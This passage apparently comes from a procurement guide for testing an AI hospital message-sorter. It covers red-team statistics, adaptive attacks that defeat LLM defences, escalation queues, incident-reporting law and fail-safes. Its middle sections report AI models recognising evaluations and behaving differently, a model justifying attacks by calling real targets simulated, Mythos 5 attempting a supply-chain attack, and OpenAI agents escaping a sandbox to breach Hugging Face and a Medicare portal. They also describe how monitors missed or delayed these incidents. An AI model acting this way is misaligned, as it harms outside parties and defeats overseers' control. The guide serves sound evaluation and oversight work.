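Grading errors also distort the reported attack success rate. If *a* is the true rate, *t* the share of successful attacks that the grader counts as successes and *f* the share of failed attacks that it counts as successes, the reported rate will average *ta* + *f*(1 − *a*). Suppose half of all attacks succeed on each of two systems. If the grader has *t* = 0.9 and *f* = 0.3 on the first system, the reported rate will average 60%. If it has *t* = 0.76 and *f* = 0.16 on the second, the reported rate will average 46%, even though the grader is right 80% of the time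 on both.

When successful attacks are rare, false alarms can outnumber them. If attackers fool the sorter in 1% of attempts, a grader that catches 90% of successes and wrongly counts 2% of failures as successes will report a success rate of nearly 3%. A doctor should therefore check every recorded success and a sample of the recorded failures.

A comparison between a product's old and new versions can also mislead if the attacks were chosen because they beat the old one. OpenAI built one set of attack prompts specifically to defeat its earlier models, and notes that those models' lower scores on it are therefore expected. If the target's red team found 50 weaknesses in version 1 and replays them on version 2, version 2 will almost certainly look better. It is fairer to give the same testers equal time to find new attacks on each version, with the same rules and graders.

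Red-teaming can be useful even if it doesn't produce a failure rate. If the sorter reliably labels one message about a stroke as routine, that proves the fault exists.

### From one attempt to many

Suppose the target reports that its red team tried 300 times to disguise an emergency as routine and never succeeded. By the rule of three, the true success rate could still be as high as 1% per attempt, and an attacker who is free to keep trying needs to succeed only once.

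If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, the chance of at least one success in *k* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*. For *p* = 0.01 and *k* = 100, that is 1 − 0.99^100, or 63%. The table applies this formula to tests of different sizes in which no attempt succeeded.

| Attempts in the test | Upper bound per attempt | Upper bound for 10 tries | Upper bound for 100 tries | Upper bound for 1,000 tries |
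|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 26% | 95% | Almost 100% |
| 300 | 1% | 10% | 63% | Almost 100% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |

These are upper bounds, so the real chance may be far lower. But if the buyer wants evidence that someone with 100 tries has less than a 5% chance of succeeding at least once, the red team needs about 5,840 attempts without a success.

The calculation assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success, that attempts don't affect each other, and that attackers will try the same kinds of things as the testers. Real attackers break all three assumptions. They learn from each answer, drop what fails and build on what nearly worked. Once someone finds a wording that works, the chance of success on the next attempt may be close to 100%, and other people can copy the wording.

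An average success rate of 1% can also describe two different systems. In one, any wording works 1% of the time, so limiting the number of messages per patient gives protection. In the other, 1 wording in 100 always works and the rest never do. A message limit slows the search for that wording but doesn't help once somebody has published it.

Attackers learn faster when they can see the result. If the sorter tells patients which label their message received, patients can reword the message until the label changes. The sorter could hide the label, but patients may still be able to guess it from how quickly somebody replies.

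A report should therefore state the success rate for several numbers of attempts. In tests of hidden instructions, the security company Gray Swan estimated the chance of at least one successful attack within 1, 10 and 15 attempts. According to OpenAI, the chance within 15 attempts was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Gray Swan took the 1,810 attacks from public contests it held in the first months of 2026, well before Astra's release, so the contestants were probably not adapting their attacks to Astra. Attackers who study Astra could succeed more often.

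### Defences that held until attackers adapted

Attacks adapted to a defence can succeed far more often than old ones. In *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025), Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, examined 12 published defences for language models. Some defended against jailbreaks, and others against prompt injection, which is text that redirects a model from its user's task. Most of the developers had reported attack success rates near zero. The researchers broke most of the defences more than 90% of the time.

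"The Attacker Moves Second" tested defences against human attackers and three automated methods. Two of these methods propose an attack, observe the outcome and improve it, and the third uses the model's internal calculations. For each defence, the researchers chose the kind of attack they thought most likely to work. Two defences that emphasise the user's real instructions let through as few as 1% of a fixed set of attacks, but more than 95% of attacks adapted to the defence. For a model trained to resist known attacks, the success rate rose from 2% with fixed attacks to 96% with adapted ones.

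Knowing how a defence works also helped attackers. One defence runs the model twice and compares its actions. An automated attacker beat it 76% of the time with no knowledge of the design and 95% of the time with full knowledge.

The researchers also held a public contest with more than 500 participants. Together, the participants broke every scenario in a selected set, while an automated search broke 69% of them. The comparison somewhat favors the participants, because a scenario counted as broken if any one of them succeeded. It still suggests that a target that used only automated attacks has left a good deal untested.

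Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers ample computing power and, in many cases, detailed feedback. Their results show that a determined attacker can break these defences, but not how often that happens to real products. The researchers still consider filters useful for stopping unskilled attackers. The sorter's maker may have good reason to keep a filter that removes suspicious instructions from patients' messages, but it can't treat the filter as secure until skilled people who know exactly how it works have tried to get past it.

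### When a model recognises a test

A clean result is also weaker evidence if the model behaves differently when a situation looks like a test. Testers check the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, for signs that it recognises a test. Apollo Research, which tested Astra for deception and sabotage before release, found that the model expressed awareness of being evaluated in 41.1% of samples at a high reasoning setting and 50.6% at the maximum. The figure for GPT-5.5 at the high setting was 27.7%. OpenAI reports that, because of Astra's awareness and a testing period of only three days, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence either way.

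Recognizing a simulation can also make a model's result look worse. Souly and colleagues found that Astra sometimes justified an attack by writing that the target was simulated. It pointed to errors in the simulation, only some of which were real. In one case it claimed that a 64-character code had 63 characters and so must be fake. The researchers remained concerned about the attacks because a model that mistakes a real system for a simulation could do serious damage.

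OpenAI compared Astra with GPT-5.6 Sol by replaying 54,218 of its employees' past coding tasks with each model. Astra received 34 flags for serious misbehaviour and Sol received 73. However, Astra's reasoning contained signs of test awareness in 9.6% of the replays, compared with 2.8% for Sol and 0.76% in the original sessions. When OpenAI left out the tasks where either model showed such signs, Astra still had 57% fewer serious flags, which makes the result more credible. But this check detects test awareness only when a model writes it down. OpenAI also found that Astra had more control over its written reasoning than Sol, so if Astra doesn't mention a test, that is weak evidence that it didn't recognise one.

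The problem is probably smaller for the message sorter than for an agent that works for hours, because one short message contains few clues. Test messages can still differ from real ones in ways that affect the labels. The buyer's team can check this in three ways:

- Show a nurse pairs of messages, one real and one written for the test, and ask which is real. If the nurse is right about half the time, the test messages are realistic.
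- Compare how often the sorter passes messages to the nurse. If it passes on 8% of the test messages but 3% of ordinary ones, the test does not resemble ordinary use.
- Send the same message twice, once from an account named "Test Patient" and once from an ordinary-looking one, and repeat this with enough messages to separate a pattern from chance.

If these checks reveal a difference, the team should rely more on old messages whose outcomes doctors already know. A contract promise about hidden behaviour may also help, but it can't replace the missing evidence.

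### Misuse and mistakes without an attacker

A red team should imitate ordinary users as well as attackers, because most people who cause trouble for the sorter won't be attacking it. A frightened patient may apologise for bothering the doctor and mention a numb arm only in the last line. A daughter may describe her father's symptoms using her own account, so that the sorter sees her age instead of his. Someone may paste in advice from a website that includes the words "this is usually harmless".

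Rare failures matter when the system handles many messages. Suppose the red team finds that the sorter sometimes overlooks an emergency in a message that also asks about something trivial, such as parking. If 5% of emergencies, or 1,000 a year, arrive in such messages, a 2% failure rate among them would cause 20 misses a year, the most the target allows from all causes.

Patients may also learn that certain words get a faster answer. If they exaggerated their symptoms and got 1% of the 1.98 million non-emergency messages labeled as emergencies, hospital staff would have another 19,800 to deal with, about twice as many in total, and real emergencies would wait longer. A red team that counts only missed emergencies would not report these false alarms.

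Hospital staff can misuse the product as well. A busy clinic might stop reading messages labelled routine on the day they arrive, because the labels have seemed reliable for months. The sorter would work as before, but each mistake would do more harm.

OpenAI's card includes a test of this type for office work, in which nobody attacks the model but the instructions are ambiguous and similar files are easy to confuse. GPT-5.6 Sol caused an unintended outcome, such as an unauthorised payment, in 18.8% of cases, and Astra in 3.4%. When OpenAI gave the models rules on when to ask the user first, the rates fell to 8.0% and 3.0%. So a buyer should check that the target's testers used the same instructions as customers' systems.

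The card also contains health results, but they are of limited help to a hospital. HealthBench Professional, on which Astra scored 64.7 out of 100, grades written answers to clinicians' questions. It doesn't measure whether a model sorts patients' messages correctly. OpenAI also corrected its published HealthBench scores for Astra after finding it had set up the test wrongly, so a buyer has reason to ask for the settings behind any score.

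### Commissioning a short exercise

The buyer should run its own red-team exercise even if the seller's report is good, because the seller chose what its testers would look at. This exercise is separate from the hidden test by emergency doctors. The red team should look only for weaknesses, while the doctors must not look for them, because their test estimates how often the sorter fails on realistic messages.

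Four people can do useful testing in two of the three weeks the earlier plan reserves for it. The security tester and emergency doctor on the buyer's team could work with an outside specialist in attacking language models and an outside nurse who has worked in a message queue. The outsiders' fees should not depend on the deal.

Before testing starts, the team should agree in writing on the version to test, the harms to look for, what counts as an attempt and a success, and how to grade severity, because severity rules written afterwards tend to favor whoever wants the deal. The target system's owner and the model's supplier must also give permission, since many suppliers forbid attacks on their models without it. The team should use invented patients and the test environment so that fake messages don't delay real ones.

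If the testers use AI agents, they need to properly block the agents' internet access. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (2026) describes how, during a test at AISI in July 2026, Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted a supply-chain attack on real people unconnected to the test. AISI then built an evaluation with 100 simulated scenarios to measure how common the behaviour was. A buyer can use the target system's incident log similarly. If one patient's emergency went unnoticed because the message was in two languages, the red team can write 50 variations of that message.

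The exercise could run as follows:

1. On the first day, the target's engineers explain the filters, the instructions to the model and the faults they already know about.
2. For three days, the doctor and the nurse imitate ordinary patients and staff, while the two security testers look for ways to hide or fake an emergency.
3. For the next three days, everyone adapts the attempts that came closest to working, with access to the sorter's labels and confidence scores.
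4. On the eighth day, the team sends messages through the whole product, including the patient's form and a practice version of the nurse's queue.
5. In the last two days, the team repeats each finding to see how often it recurs, grades its severity and writes the report.

The team should log every attempt, including the failures, because nobody can calculate a rate from successes alone.

The buyer can also test the red team on faults the target has already fixed. Suppose the target's records show five serious faults that its engineers repaired last year. If the target can restore the old version in the test environment, the buyer can ask the red team to examine it for a day without mentioning those faults. Finding four of the five would give the buyer some reason to trust the team, but if it finds none, a clean report from it means very little.

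### Few findings, many findings and open findings

The number of findings depends on the testers and the rules of the test as well as the product. A report with two findings is encouraging if skilled testers spent 250 hours, knew the defences and found most of the faults in the old version. After 20 hours with a fixed list of prompts, two findings may be only the first of many. The buyer should also look at when the findings came. If the team had ten in the first two days and none in the last four, it may have run out of ideas or found all the product's obvious weaknesses. If it was still finding two a day when time ran out, there are almost certainly more.

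The buyer should group findings by cause before counting them. Suppose the team reports 40 findings, and 30 involve messages longer than a page. One change to how the sorter reads long messages might fix all 30. The other ten could be harder to fix if each has a different cause. As with a list of defeaters, the number of findings may only reflect how hard the seller looked, so the buyer should give more weight to how severe they are and how quickly the target repaired them.

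A repair needs a retest with new attempts. If the testers hid an emergency behind a question about parking, a new rule about parking could be enough for the target to pass a repeat of the same message. The retest should hide emergencies behind questions about bills, prescriptions and visiting hours. It should also include ordinary messages, since a crude repair may send too many of them to the nurse. The nurse's queue now receives 60,000 messages a year, and a repair that sends it another 1% of all messages would add 20,000 a year.

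It may be reasonable for a buyer to accept findings that the seller hasn't fixed, but the seller's severity rating isn't enough to decide. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes two flaws that testers from the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found in ChatGPT Agent, which can operate a computer for its user. The testers first thought that other protections would stop attackers from exploiting the flaws. They then combined the flaws with a technique for hijacking the AI agent, and the attack worked about half the time.

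The same can happen without an attacker. Suppose the sorter's list has two open findings, both rated low. The sorter reads only the first 4,000 characters of a message, and one hospital's form places the patient's earlier messages above the new one. Either fault alone rarely matters, but together they mean a patient with a long message history could report chest pain in text the sorter never reads.

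For each open finding, the buyer should ask who accepted it, what protects patients until it is fixed, when the fix is due and which other findings could make it worse. The buyer should also check whether the finding is in the hazard log. If it isn't, the safety case probably doesn't account for it.

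## Testing the escalation paths

Until the target fixes an open finding, patients depend on somebody noticing an error in time to act on it. The company needs three escalation paths: the nurse's queue, the route to someone who can stop the service, and a way to tell customers, regulators and the people harmed that something has gone wrong.

For each path, the buyer should find out what triggers it, who receives the warning, what that person knows and may do, how long they have, and what happens if nobody answers. The table shows answers that would satisfy a buyer of the message sorter. The target has promised only one of these, the 10-minute limit.

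| Question | A doubtful message | Stopping the service | Telling people outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The model's confidence falls below a set level | Staff find an emergency labelled routine | An error harms a patient, or nearly does |
| Recipient | A nurse | The target's on-call engineer and clinical safety officer | Each affected hospital's safety officer, and any regulator the law names |
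| Information | The whole message and the patient's phone number | The message, its label, the software version and the hospitals using it | What happened, who may be at risk and what to do meanwhile |
| Authority | Change the label and call the patient | Switch off sorting without asking anyone in sales | Reread old messages and contact patients |
| Deadline | 10 minutes | 30 minutes | 24 hours for hospitals, the legal limit for regulators |
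| If nobody answers | The message goes to emergency staff | Sorting stops | The target phones the hospital's duty manager |

If a procedure has nothing in the last row, it works only while the right person is awake and near a phone.

### How long a doubtful message waits

The buyer can check the 10-minute promise with arithmetic before seeing any records. The sorter passes 60,000 messages a year to nurses, or about 164 a day. If the busiest hour brings a tenth of the day's messages, or 16.4, and each takes a nurse 6 minutes, one nurse can handle only 10 an hour and would keep falling further behind. Two nurses can handle 20 an hour, but messages would still wait 12.5 minutes on average.

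The wait is long because messages don't arrive evenly. Two nurses would be busy 82% of the time, so they would have little spare time to catch up when several messages arrive together, and they can't work ahead during quiet periods.

The usual model for such a queue is M/M/c, or Erlang C. If λ messages arrive per hour and each of *c* nurses can handle μ per hour, the mean wait is *C*/(*c*μ − λ), where *C* is the probability that every nurse is busy when a message arrives. For two nurses, *C* is 2ρ²/(1 + ρ), where ρ is the share of time they are busy. If ρ is 0.822, *C* is 0.742 and the mean wait is 0.742/(20 − 16.44), or 0.208 hours. The table applies the model to different numbers of nurses, and to a sorter that passes on 6% of messages instead of 3%.

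| Share passed to nurses | Messages in the busiest hour | Nurses | Time busy | Mean wait | Messages waiting over 10 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 16.4 | 2 | 82% | 12.5 minutes | 41% |
| 3% | 16.4 | 3 | 55% | 1.3 minutes | 3% |
| 6% | 32.9 | 3 | Overloaded | Keeps growing | Keeps growing |
| 6% | 32.9 | 4 | 82% | 5.4 minutes | 19% |
| 6% | 32.9 | 5 | 66% | 1.1 minutes | 2% |

A third nurse cuts the average wait by about 90%. But the target is for a nurse to see every message within 10 minutes, and even with three nurses, about one message every two days would wait longer in the busiest hour alone. A target that covers 99% of messages would be easier to meet and to check, and four nurses could meet it at the current volume.

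In the model, messages arrive at random and independently, handling times vary widely around the 6-minute average, nurses take messages in order from one shared queue, and the busy period lasts long enough for the queue to reach a steady average length. Some of these assumptions can make the estimated wait too high. If every message took exactly 6 minutes, the wait with two nurses would be roughly half as long, and a rush that lasts only an hour may end before the queue gets that long. The estimate can also be too low, because nurses take breaks and hospitals assign them other work. If one of three nurses leaves the queue, the average wait rises from 1.3 minutes back to 12.5.

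The shared queue matters most. If ten hospitals of equal size each had one nurse for their own queue, the average wait would be about 1.2 minutes. A shared team of three achieves almost the same wait with seven fewer nurses. The buyer should therefore ask who employs the nurses and whether they have other duties, and compare the estimated wait with the recorded waits for each hour.

### The price of asking nurses more often

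The target can make the sorter safer by requiring it to be more confident before it labels a message on its own. Suppose the sorter now labels 40 emergencies a year as routine, which a clean test with 600 emergencies can't rule out, and that 25 of the 40 had confidence scores only just above the cut-off. Passing 6% of messages to nurses instead of 3% would let the nurses catch those 25. That would leave 15 misses, which is within the target's limit.

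The change would double the nurses' load to 120,000 messages a year. At 6 minutes each, the extra 60,000 messages would take 6,000 hours of nursing time, or 240 hours for each additional emergency caught. A hospital may consider that worthwhile, or it may find that staff would save more patients by spending those hours reading routine messages sooner.

Changing the cut-off without hiring anyone could make patients less safe. Two nurses would receive about 33 messages in the busiest hour and clear 20. By the end of the hour, a new message would wait nearly 40 minutes, even if it was an emergency that the sorter had correctly passed on as doubtful.

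### When people stop checking

The queue calculation assumes that a nurse who sees a message makes the right decision. But people often follow a machine's suggestion when their own judgement would have been better, which researchers call automation bias. In an experiment that Thomas Dratsch and colleagues published in 2023, 27 radiologists rated mammograms with the help of suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. Even the most experienced group fell from 82% to 46%.

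The design of the nurse's screen could create the same problem, although the experiment was small and reading a patient's message differs from reading a mammogram. If the screen shows "probably routine" above a doubtful message, some nurses will accept the suggestion. The target could hide the model's guess until the nurse has chosen a label. A low rate of disagreement between nurses and the model doesn't show whether the nurses are checking, because the model may be right. The buyer can find out by mixing in test messages whose correct labels doctors have already agreed on.

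Frequent warnings also lose their effect, which hospitals call alarm fatigue. Jessica Ancker and colleagues (2017) studied how 112 primary care clinicians responded to reminders on their computers. Clinicians were 30% less likely to accept a reminder with each additional one in the same visit. The study was observational, so busy or complicated visits may explain part of the fall. Still, at the 6% setting nurses would read 2,400 extra messages for each emergency the sorter would otherwise have missed, and they would probably read the later ones less carefully.

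Better attention from nurses won't help patients whose emergencies the sorter confidently labels routine. Those patients need another way to reach a person. Healthdirect's *An AI health assistant Australians can trust* describes an assistant whose users can switch to a nurse at any point. A button for this in the sorter's message form would let patients escalate their own cases. It would also add to the nurses' workload, so the target would have to include those requests in its staffing estimate.

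### When every request comes at once

A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 showed what can happen when requests for human help are not independent. At one point 130,000 customers had no power, according to Bloomberg's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025), and Waymo's driverless taxis stopped in the middle of the street with their hazard lights flashing.

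Waymo's cars treat a dark traffic signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes ask a remote employee to confirm that it is safe to continue. Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) reports Waymo's explanation of what happened during a power cut in San Francisco. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the power cut caused a spike in requests for confirmation. Some answers came late, and the waiting cars added to congestion on already overwhelmed streets.

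An employee could probably have answered any one of those requests easily, but the power cut prompted many cars to send them at the same time. It may also have made the employees harder to reach, since Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes that it knocked out cellular networks. Philip Koopman, an expert on self-driving vehicle safety, told Fortune (2025) that the cars' software did not appear to have failed and called the episode an "operational management failure".

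An outside audit offers limited reassurance against this kind of failure. Techyes' *Waymo san francisco power outage* reports that in November, a month before the power cut, Waymo announced that the German inspection company TÜV SÜD had audited its remote assistance programme against industry best practices. The article found no figures for how many remote assistants Waymo had available at once. A buyer shown a similar certificate should first ask for that number, then ask whether the auditor tested a surge in requests.

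Bloomberg's *Waymo to Update Software Across Fleet After Major Power Failure* (2025) reports that Waymo promised to strengthen its cars' software to handle power cuts better. If this makes the cars request help less often, it may protect the service better than hiring extra staff who would have little to do on an ordinary day. The order in which staff answer requests can also matter. A commentary from Stanford Law School's Center for Internet and Society points out that some robotaxis were blocking others, so clearing the streets could require staff to free particular cars first.

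Doubtful messages could surge during a heatwave, or after the sorter's supplier changes the model in a way that lowers confidence scores. If their share rose from 3% to 12% at the busiest time of day, three nurses would receive 66 messages an hour and clear 30. After two hours, about 70 messages would be waiting, and the newest would wait well over two hours if nurses took them in order of arrival. The target should therefore have a rule for changing the order, such as reading messages that mention chest pain or breathing first, and a list of people it can call in. The buyer should also ask for the waiting times on the worst day so far, because an annual average would not show them.

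### Reaching someone who can stop the service

A nurse can correct one label, but if a new software version is mislabelling every message longer than a page, someone must stop that version. OpenAI's published information about one of its own failures shows how an alert can reach the right people without leading them to stop the system.

In July 2026, OpenAI models being tested on their hacking skills escaped their isolated environment and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a security tool had raised an alert on 27 June, and staff had traced it to AI agents using an improvised message board. The on-call staff decided the evaluation did not need to stop.

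The timeline in OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) shows that the agents first ran code on Hugging Face's systems on 11 July. OpenAI began stopping the evaluation runs on 19 July, after another alert that came 22 days after the one in June. An internal team had also seen the message board and the forbidden internet access in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident on 5 July did not know about the message board or understand its significance.

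Someone received the June alert and investigated it, but the staff didn't know about the earlier sighting and were free to let the run continue while the alert's meaning was still unclear. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) announced a rule in August under which such doubt now leads to a pause. The limits are 30 minutes for raising an alert and another 30 for assessing it, so a dangerous run could continue for about an hour after the first sign of trouble even if everyone meets them.

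In October, OpenAI gave faster times, with urgent alerts typically reaching its security and training teams within 15 minutes when paging is on, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. In September, a model in training found a way onto the internet. The monitors flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. OpenAI then stopped training its most advanced models for 11 days, as The Tribune's *OpenAI expands AI safety monitoring after agents breach restricted environments* reports.

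The qualifier "when paging is on" matters because false alarms prevent OpenAI from running alerts around the clock for all its work, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026), a Spanish-language report on the same announcement. Only alerts from frontier training can wake someone at any hour. For most other activity, alerts reach staff during working hours, and for internal use of OpenAI's coding tool Codex they are off. Some critical alerts can pause the work automatically, and OpenAI is developing a safeguard that would pause it whenever nobody rules out a critical alert within 30 minutes. A buyer should ask any target for the same details, since an average response time may leave out nights when no alert would have reached anyone.

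OpenAI also replayed the recorded behaviour from July with its new monitors running. The monitors raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents first escaped and more than 30 hours before the break-in at Hugging Face. OpenAI believes this would have given its staff time to intervene. These are the company's own figures, and Diario TI found no published independent validation. OpenAI improved the monitors after studying this incident, so they could be expected to catch it. The replay also tested only whether the monitors would raise an alert, not whether staff would act on it. In June, staff received an alert two weeks before the break-in and let the evaluation continue.

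The sorter's maker has a harder decision than OpenAI in one respect, because stopping the sorter can delay care. Staff would have to read every message unsorted, and an emergency might wait behind a hundred appointment requests. The target and the hospitals should therefore agree beforehand on what justifies a stop. For example, one confirmed emergency labelled routine could lead to an immediate search for similar messages, and a second from the same cause within a week could stop the sorter at every hospital using that version. Each hospital should also be able to switch off its own service without waiting for the target.

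### Telling customers, regulators and patients

A company can stop a fault quickly and still fail to tell the people affected. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent that had been researching medical spending broke into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance programme, and retrieved non-public data. OpenAI said it found no evidence that the agent had accessed patients' records. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs the response from emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament.

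| Date in Australia | What happened | Time since the previous entry |
|---|---|---|
| 19 June (18 June in some accounts) | The agent enters the portal | |
| 12 August at the latest | OpenAI's security team records the incident | Up to 54 days |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare | At least 29 days |
| 11 September | The agency's security staff read the email | Almost 36 hours |
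| 15 September | The agency confirms the vulnerability | 4 days |

The delay before 12 August was a failure of detection, and the Australian government shares some responsibility for it. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said an investigation would examine why government systems had also missed the breach, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026). OpenAI knew about the incident throughout the next 29 days. It said it waited because it wanted to finish its investigation and give agencies a detailed account, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026). OpenAI has acknowledged that it should have shared its preliminary findings sooner.

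OpenAI also chose a poor recipient. It wrote to an address meant for cybersecurity tips from the public, which the agency checked once a day. The prime minister's office and the national cybersecurity coordinator heard about the email nine days after it arrived. A hospital supplier that sends an urgent safety warning to a general support address can expect similar delays. The supplier should have a named contact and a phone number for each hospital, and keep trying until somebody confirms they have read the warning.

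Several laws now set deadlines for reporting AI incidents to authorities:

| Law | Who must report | Deadline | In force |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk systems, to the national authority where the incident occurred | 15 days after becoming aware of a serious incident, 10 days for a death, 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure | In practice, when the high-risk rules apply, in December 2027 or August 2028 |
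| California's SB 53 | Developers of frontier models, to the state's Office of Emergency Services | 15 days after discovering a critical safety incident. If it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, 24 hours to a suitable authority | 1 January 2026 |
| New York's RAISE Act | Developers of frontier models, to the state | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |

In some cases the EU deadline runs from the day the organisation using the system became aware of the incident, so it can start before the target knows about the incident. If a hospital takes nine days to tell the target about a death, the target may have one day left to report it. The Act allows a company to send an incomplete report first and the rest later, so an unfinished investigation doesn't justify missing the deadline.

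If the sorter is a medical device, most of its incidents fall under the EU's medical device rules instead. Those rules already apply and set similar reporting deadlines of 15, 10 and 2 days. In the United States, device makers generally have 30 days to report a death or serious injury to the Food and Drug Administration. The buyer's lawyers should confirm which regime applies, since that depends on the classification the target recorded.

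The two state laws probably don't apply to the target, which rents its model, but they may apply to the model's supplier. Even then, the target might not be warned, because the supplier would report to the state and not to its customers. The laws also concern very serious events. California's definition mostly involves death, injury or catastrophic risk, so the Medicare break-in might not have counted. For less serious incidents, whether the target is warned depends on its contract with the supplier, and whether hospitals are warned depends on their contracts with the target.

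The law may not require anyone to tell the patient. The hospital usually has the patient's details and the duty of care, while the target knows which messages a fault affected. The contract should therefore require the target to give each hospital a list of those messages within a fixed time, and the hospital should decide who calls the patients. Regulators also expect a company's first account of an incident to include everything it already knows about it, as the robotaxi company Cruise learned after a collision in 2023.

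### Tests the buyer can run

The buyer should start by tracing five past incidents from the first sign of trouble to the last notice. The buyer should choose them, because the seller will naturally offer the ones it handled well. A useful set would include an incident that a customer found, one that began at night, one that the model's supplier caused, one that staff decided not to escalate, and a near miss. The times should come from emails, phone records and system logs, as people who write incident reports afterwards tend to remember a tidier sequence. Here is an invented trace for the sorter:

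| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 02:10 | The sorter labels a message about a possible stroke as routine |
| 08:40 | A receptionist reads the message and calls an ambulance |
| 09:20 | The hospital emails the target's support address |
| 13:50 | An engineer opens the email |
| 14:15 | The engineer finds the cause, which affects every hospital |
| 16:30 | The clinical safety officer learns of it and stops the new version |
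| 11:00 the next day | The target warns the other hospitals |

The engineer found the cause in 25 minutes, but the email went unread for four and a half hours, the person who could stop the software was told more than two hours after the diagnosis, and the other hospitals waited until the next morning to hear. A phone line and a clear rule would remove most of that delay at little cost. If the delays occur in the same place in all five incidents, the buyer can estimate what the fix will cost before agreeing a price.

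The next test is to call the on-call number. A senior manager at the target must agree beforehand, but the people on duty shouldn't know when the call will come. The buyer should use the number printed in a hospital's instructions, because it may be out of date, and call at least three times, perhaps at 3 a.m. on a Sunday, during a shift change and on a public holiday. The caller should say at once that this is a test, then ask whether the person answering can stop the sorter and, if not, who can. If even one call goes unreturned, the buyer has reason to look more closely at the rota, though three quick answers don't prove that the line always works.

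Finally, the buyer should watch a drill in the test environment, with invented patients and with nurses who are not covering the real queue. The team could send three nurses 60 doubtful messages in an hour, twice as many as they can handle, and ask one nurse to leave after 20 minutes. Ten of the messages should be emergencies that the screen suggests are routine. Observers record the longest wait, how many of the ten emergencies the nurses recognise, and when somebody calls for help. Even if the nurses recognise all ten, they could still miss about one in four such messages in the long run, so the drill is mainly useful for exposing a weak process.

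The same drill can test the other paths. Halfway through, an observer tells the on-call engineer that two of the missed emergencies share a cause, and the first person the engineer phones has instructions not to answer. Once the engineer reaches someone who can stop the sorter, the target's staff have an hour to write the notice to hospitals with whatever facts they have by then. The buyer's emergency doctor should check whether a hospital could tell from the notice which patients to call first.

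## Testing the fail-safes

An on-call engineer can help only if there is a safe fallback to switch to, and some failures cause harm before anyone can respond. The buyer therefore needs to know what state the system enters when a part fails, how long it takes to get there, and whether anyone has tested this.

### Choosing the safe state

A safe state is one in which a failed system causes no unacceptable harm. Which state is safe depends on the use. If a bank's loan software stops, applicants wait a day longer for a decision, which rarely hurts them. A driverless car that stops in a fast lane may cause a crash. If the message sorter stops and patients' messages pile up unread, emergencies wait with appointment requests, so the target can't treat "off" as safe. The sorter is in a safe state only if a person reads every message soon enough to treat an emergency.

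One product can need several safe states. If the sorter fails in the daytime, it could send every message unsorted to hospital staff. At the hospital that uses it overnight for surgical patients, nobody reads ordinary messages until morning, so the same fail-safe would leave those patients waiting for hours. The patients send about 110 messages a night, which would take 11 hours to read at 6 minutes each. The hospital would therefore need either one or two nurses awake to read them, or a notice on the form with a phone number that somebody answers.

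Most safe states are safe only for a while. Loan applicants can wait a day, but one of them could lose a house if the delay lasts a month. The buyer should ask the target to write down the safe state for each use, how long it stays safe, and what has to be true for it to work.

Engineers have several ways of reaching a safe state, and most products combine them.

| Design | In the message sorter | How it can fail |
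|---|---|---|
| Stop | Sorting ends and a warning appears | Nobody takes over the messages |
| Reduced service | The sorter handles short messages and nurses read the long ones | The fault affects short messages too |
| Simpler backup | A fixed list of words, such as "chest pain", moves messages to the front | Patients describe emergencies in other words |
| Handover to people | Nurses read everything | There are too few nurses |
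| Undoing actions | Engineers restore the previous version and relabel recent messages | The old version no longer works, or a patient has already waited too long |
| Limits on permissions and spending | The sorter can label messages but not delete them, and can't exceed a set bill from its supplier | The limit is too high, or reaching it stops sorting with no fallback |

Limits are valuable because they work before anyone has noticed a fault. Undoing actions protects patients least, since correcting a label doesn't make up for the hours a patient has already waited.

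### Cruise and the car that pulled over

A fail-safe can work as its designers intended and still injure someone. On 2 October 2023, a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi ran over her and stopped. It then moved again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet.

In January 2024, Cruise gave California's utilities regulator two outside reports on the accident (Cruise, 2024). The law firm Quinn Emanuel examined the company's conduct, and the engineering firm Exponent examined the technical causes.

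After a severe collision, Cruise's software was supposed to make an emergency stop and keep the car where it was. After a milder one, it would move the car to the outermost lane to avoid blocking traffic. Exponent found that just before the impact, the sensors used to locate the collision detected only the pedestrian's raised leg. The software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact and had the car pull over. The car was already in the outermost lane and could have stayed there, but an error in its map kept the software from detecting this.

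| Time after impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 1.78 seconds | The car stops |
| 1.83 seconds | It starts to pull over, with the pedestrian underneath |
| 3.8 seconds | A wheel spins because her body is resisting the movement |
| Within 5 seconds | Remote staff connect and see the car already pulling over |
| 5.8 seconds | The software detects a problem with the wheels and begins to stop the car |
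| 8.8 seconds | The car comes to rest |

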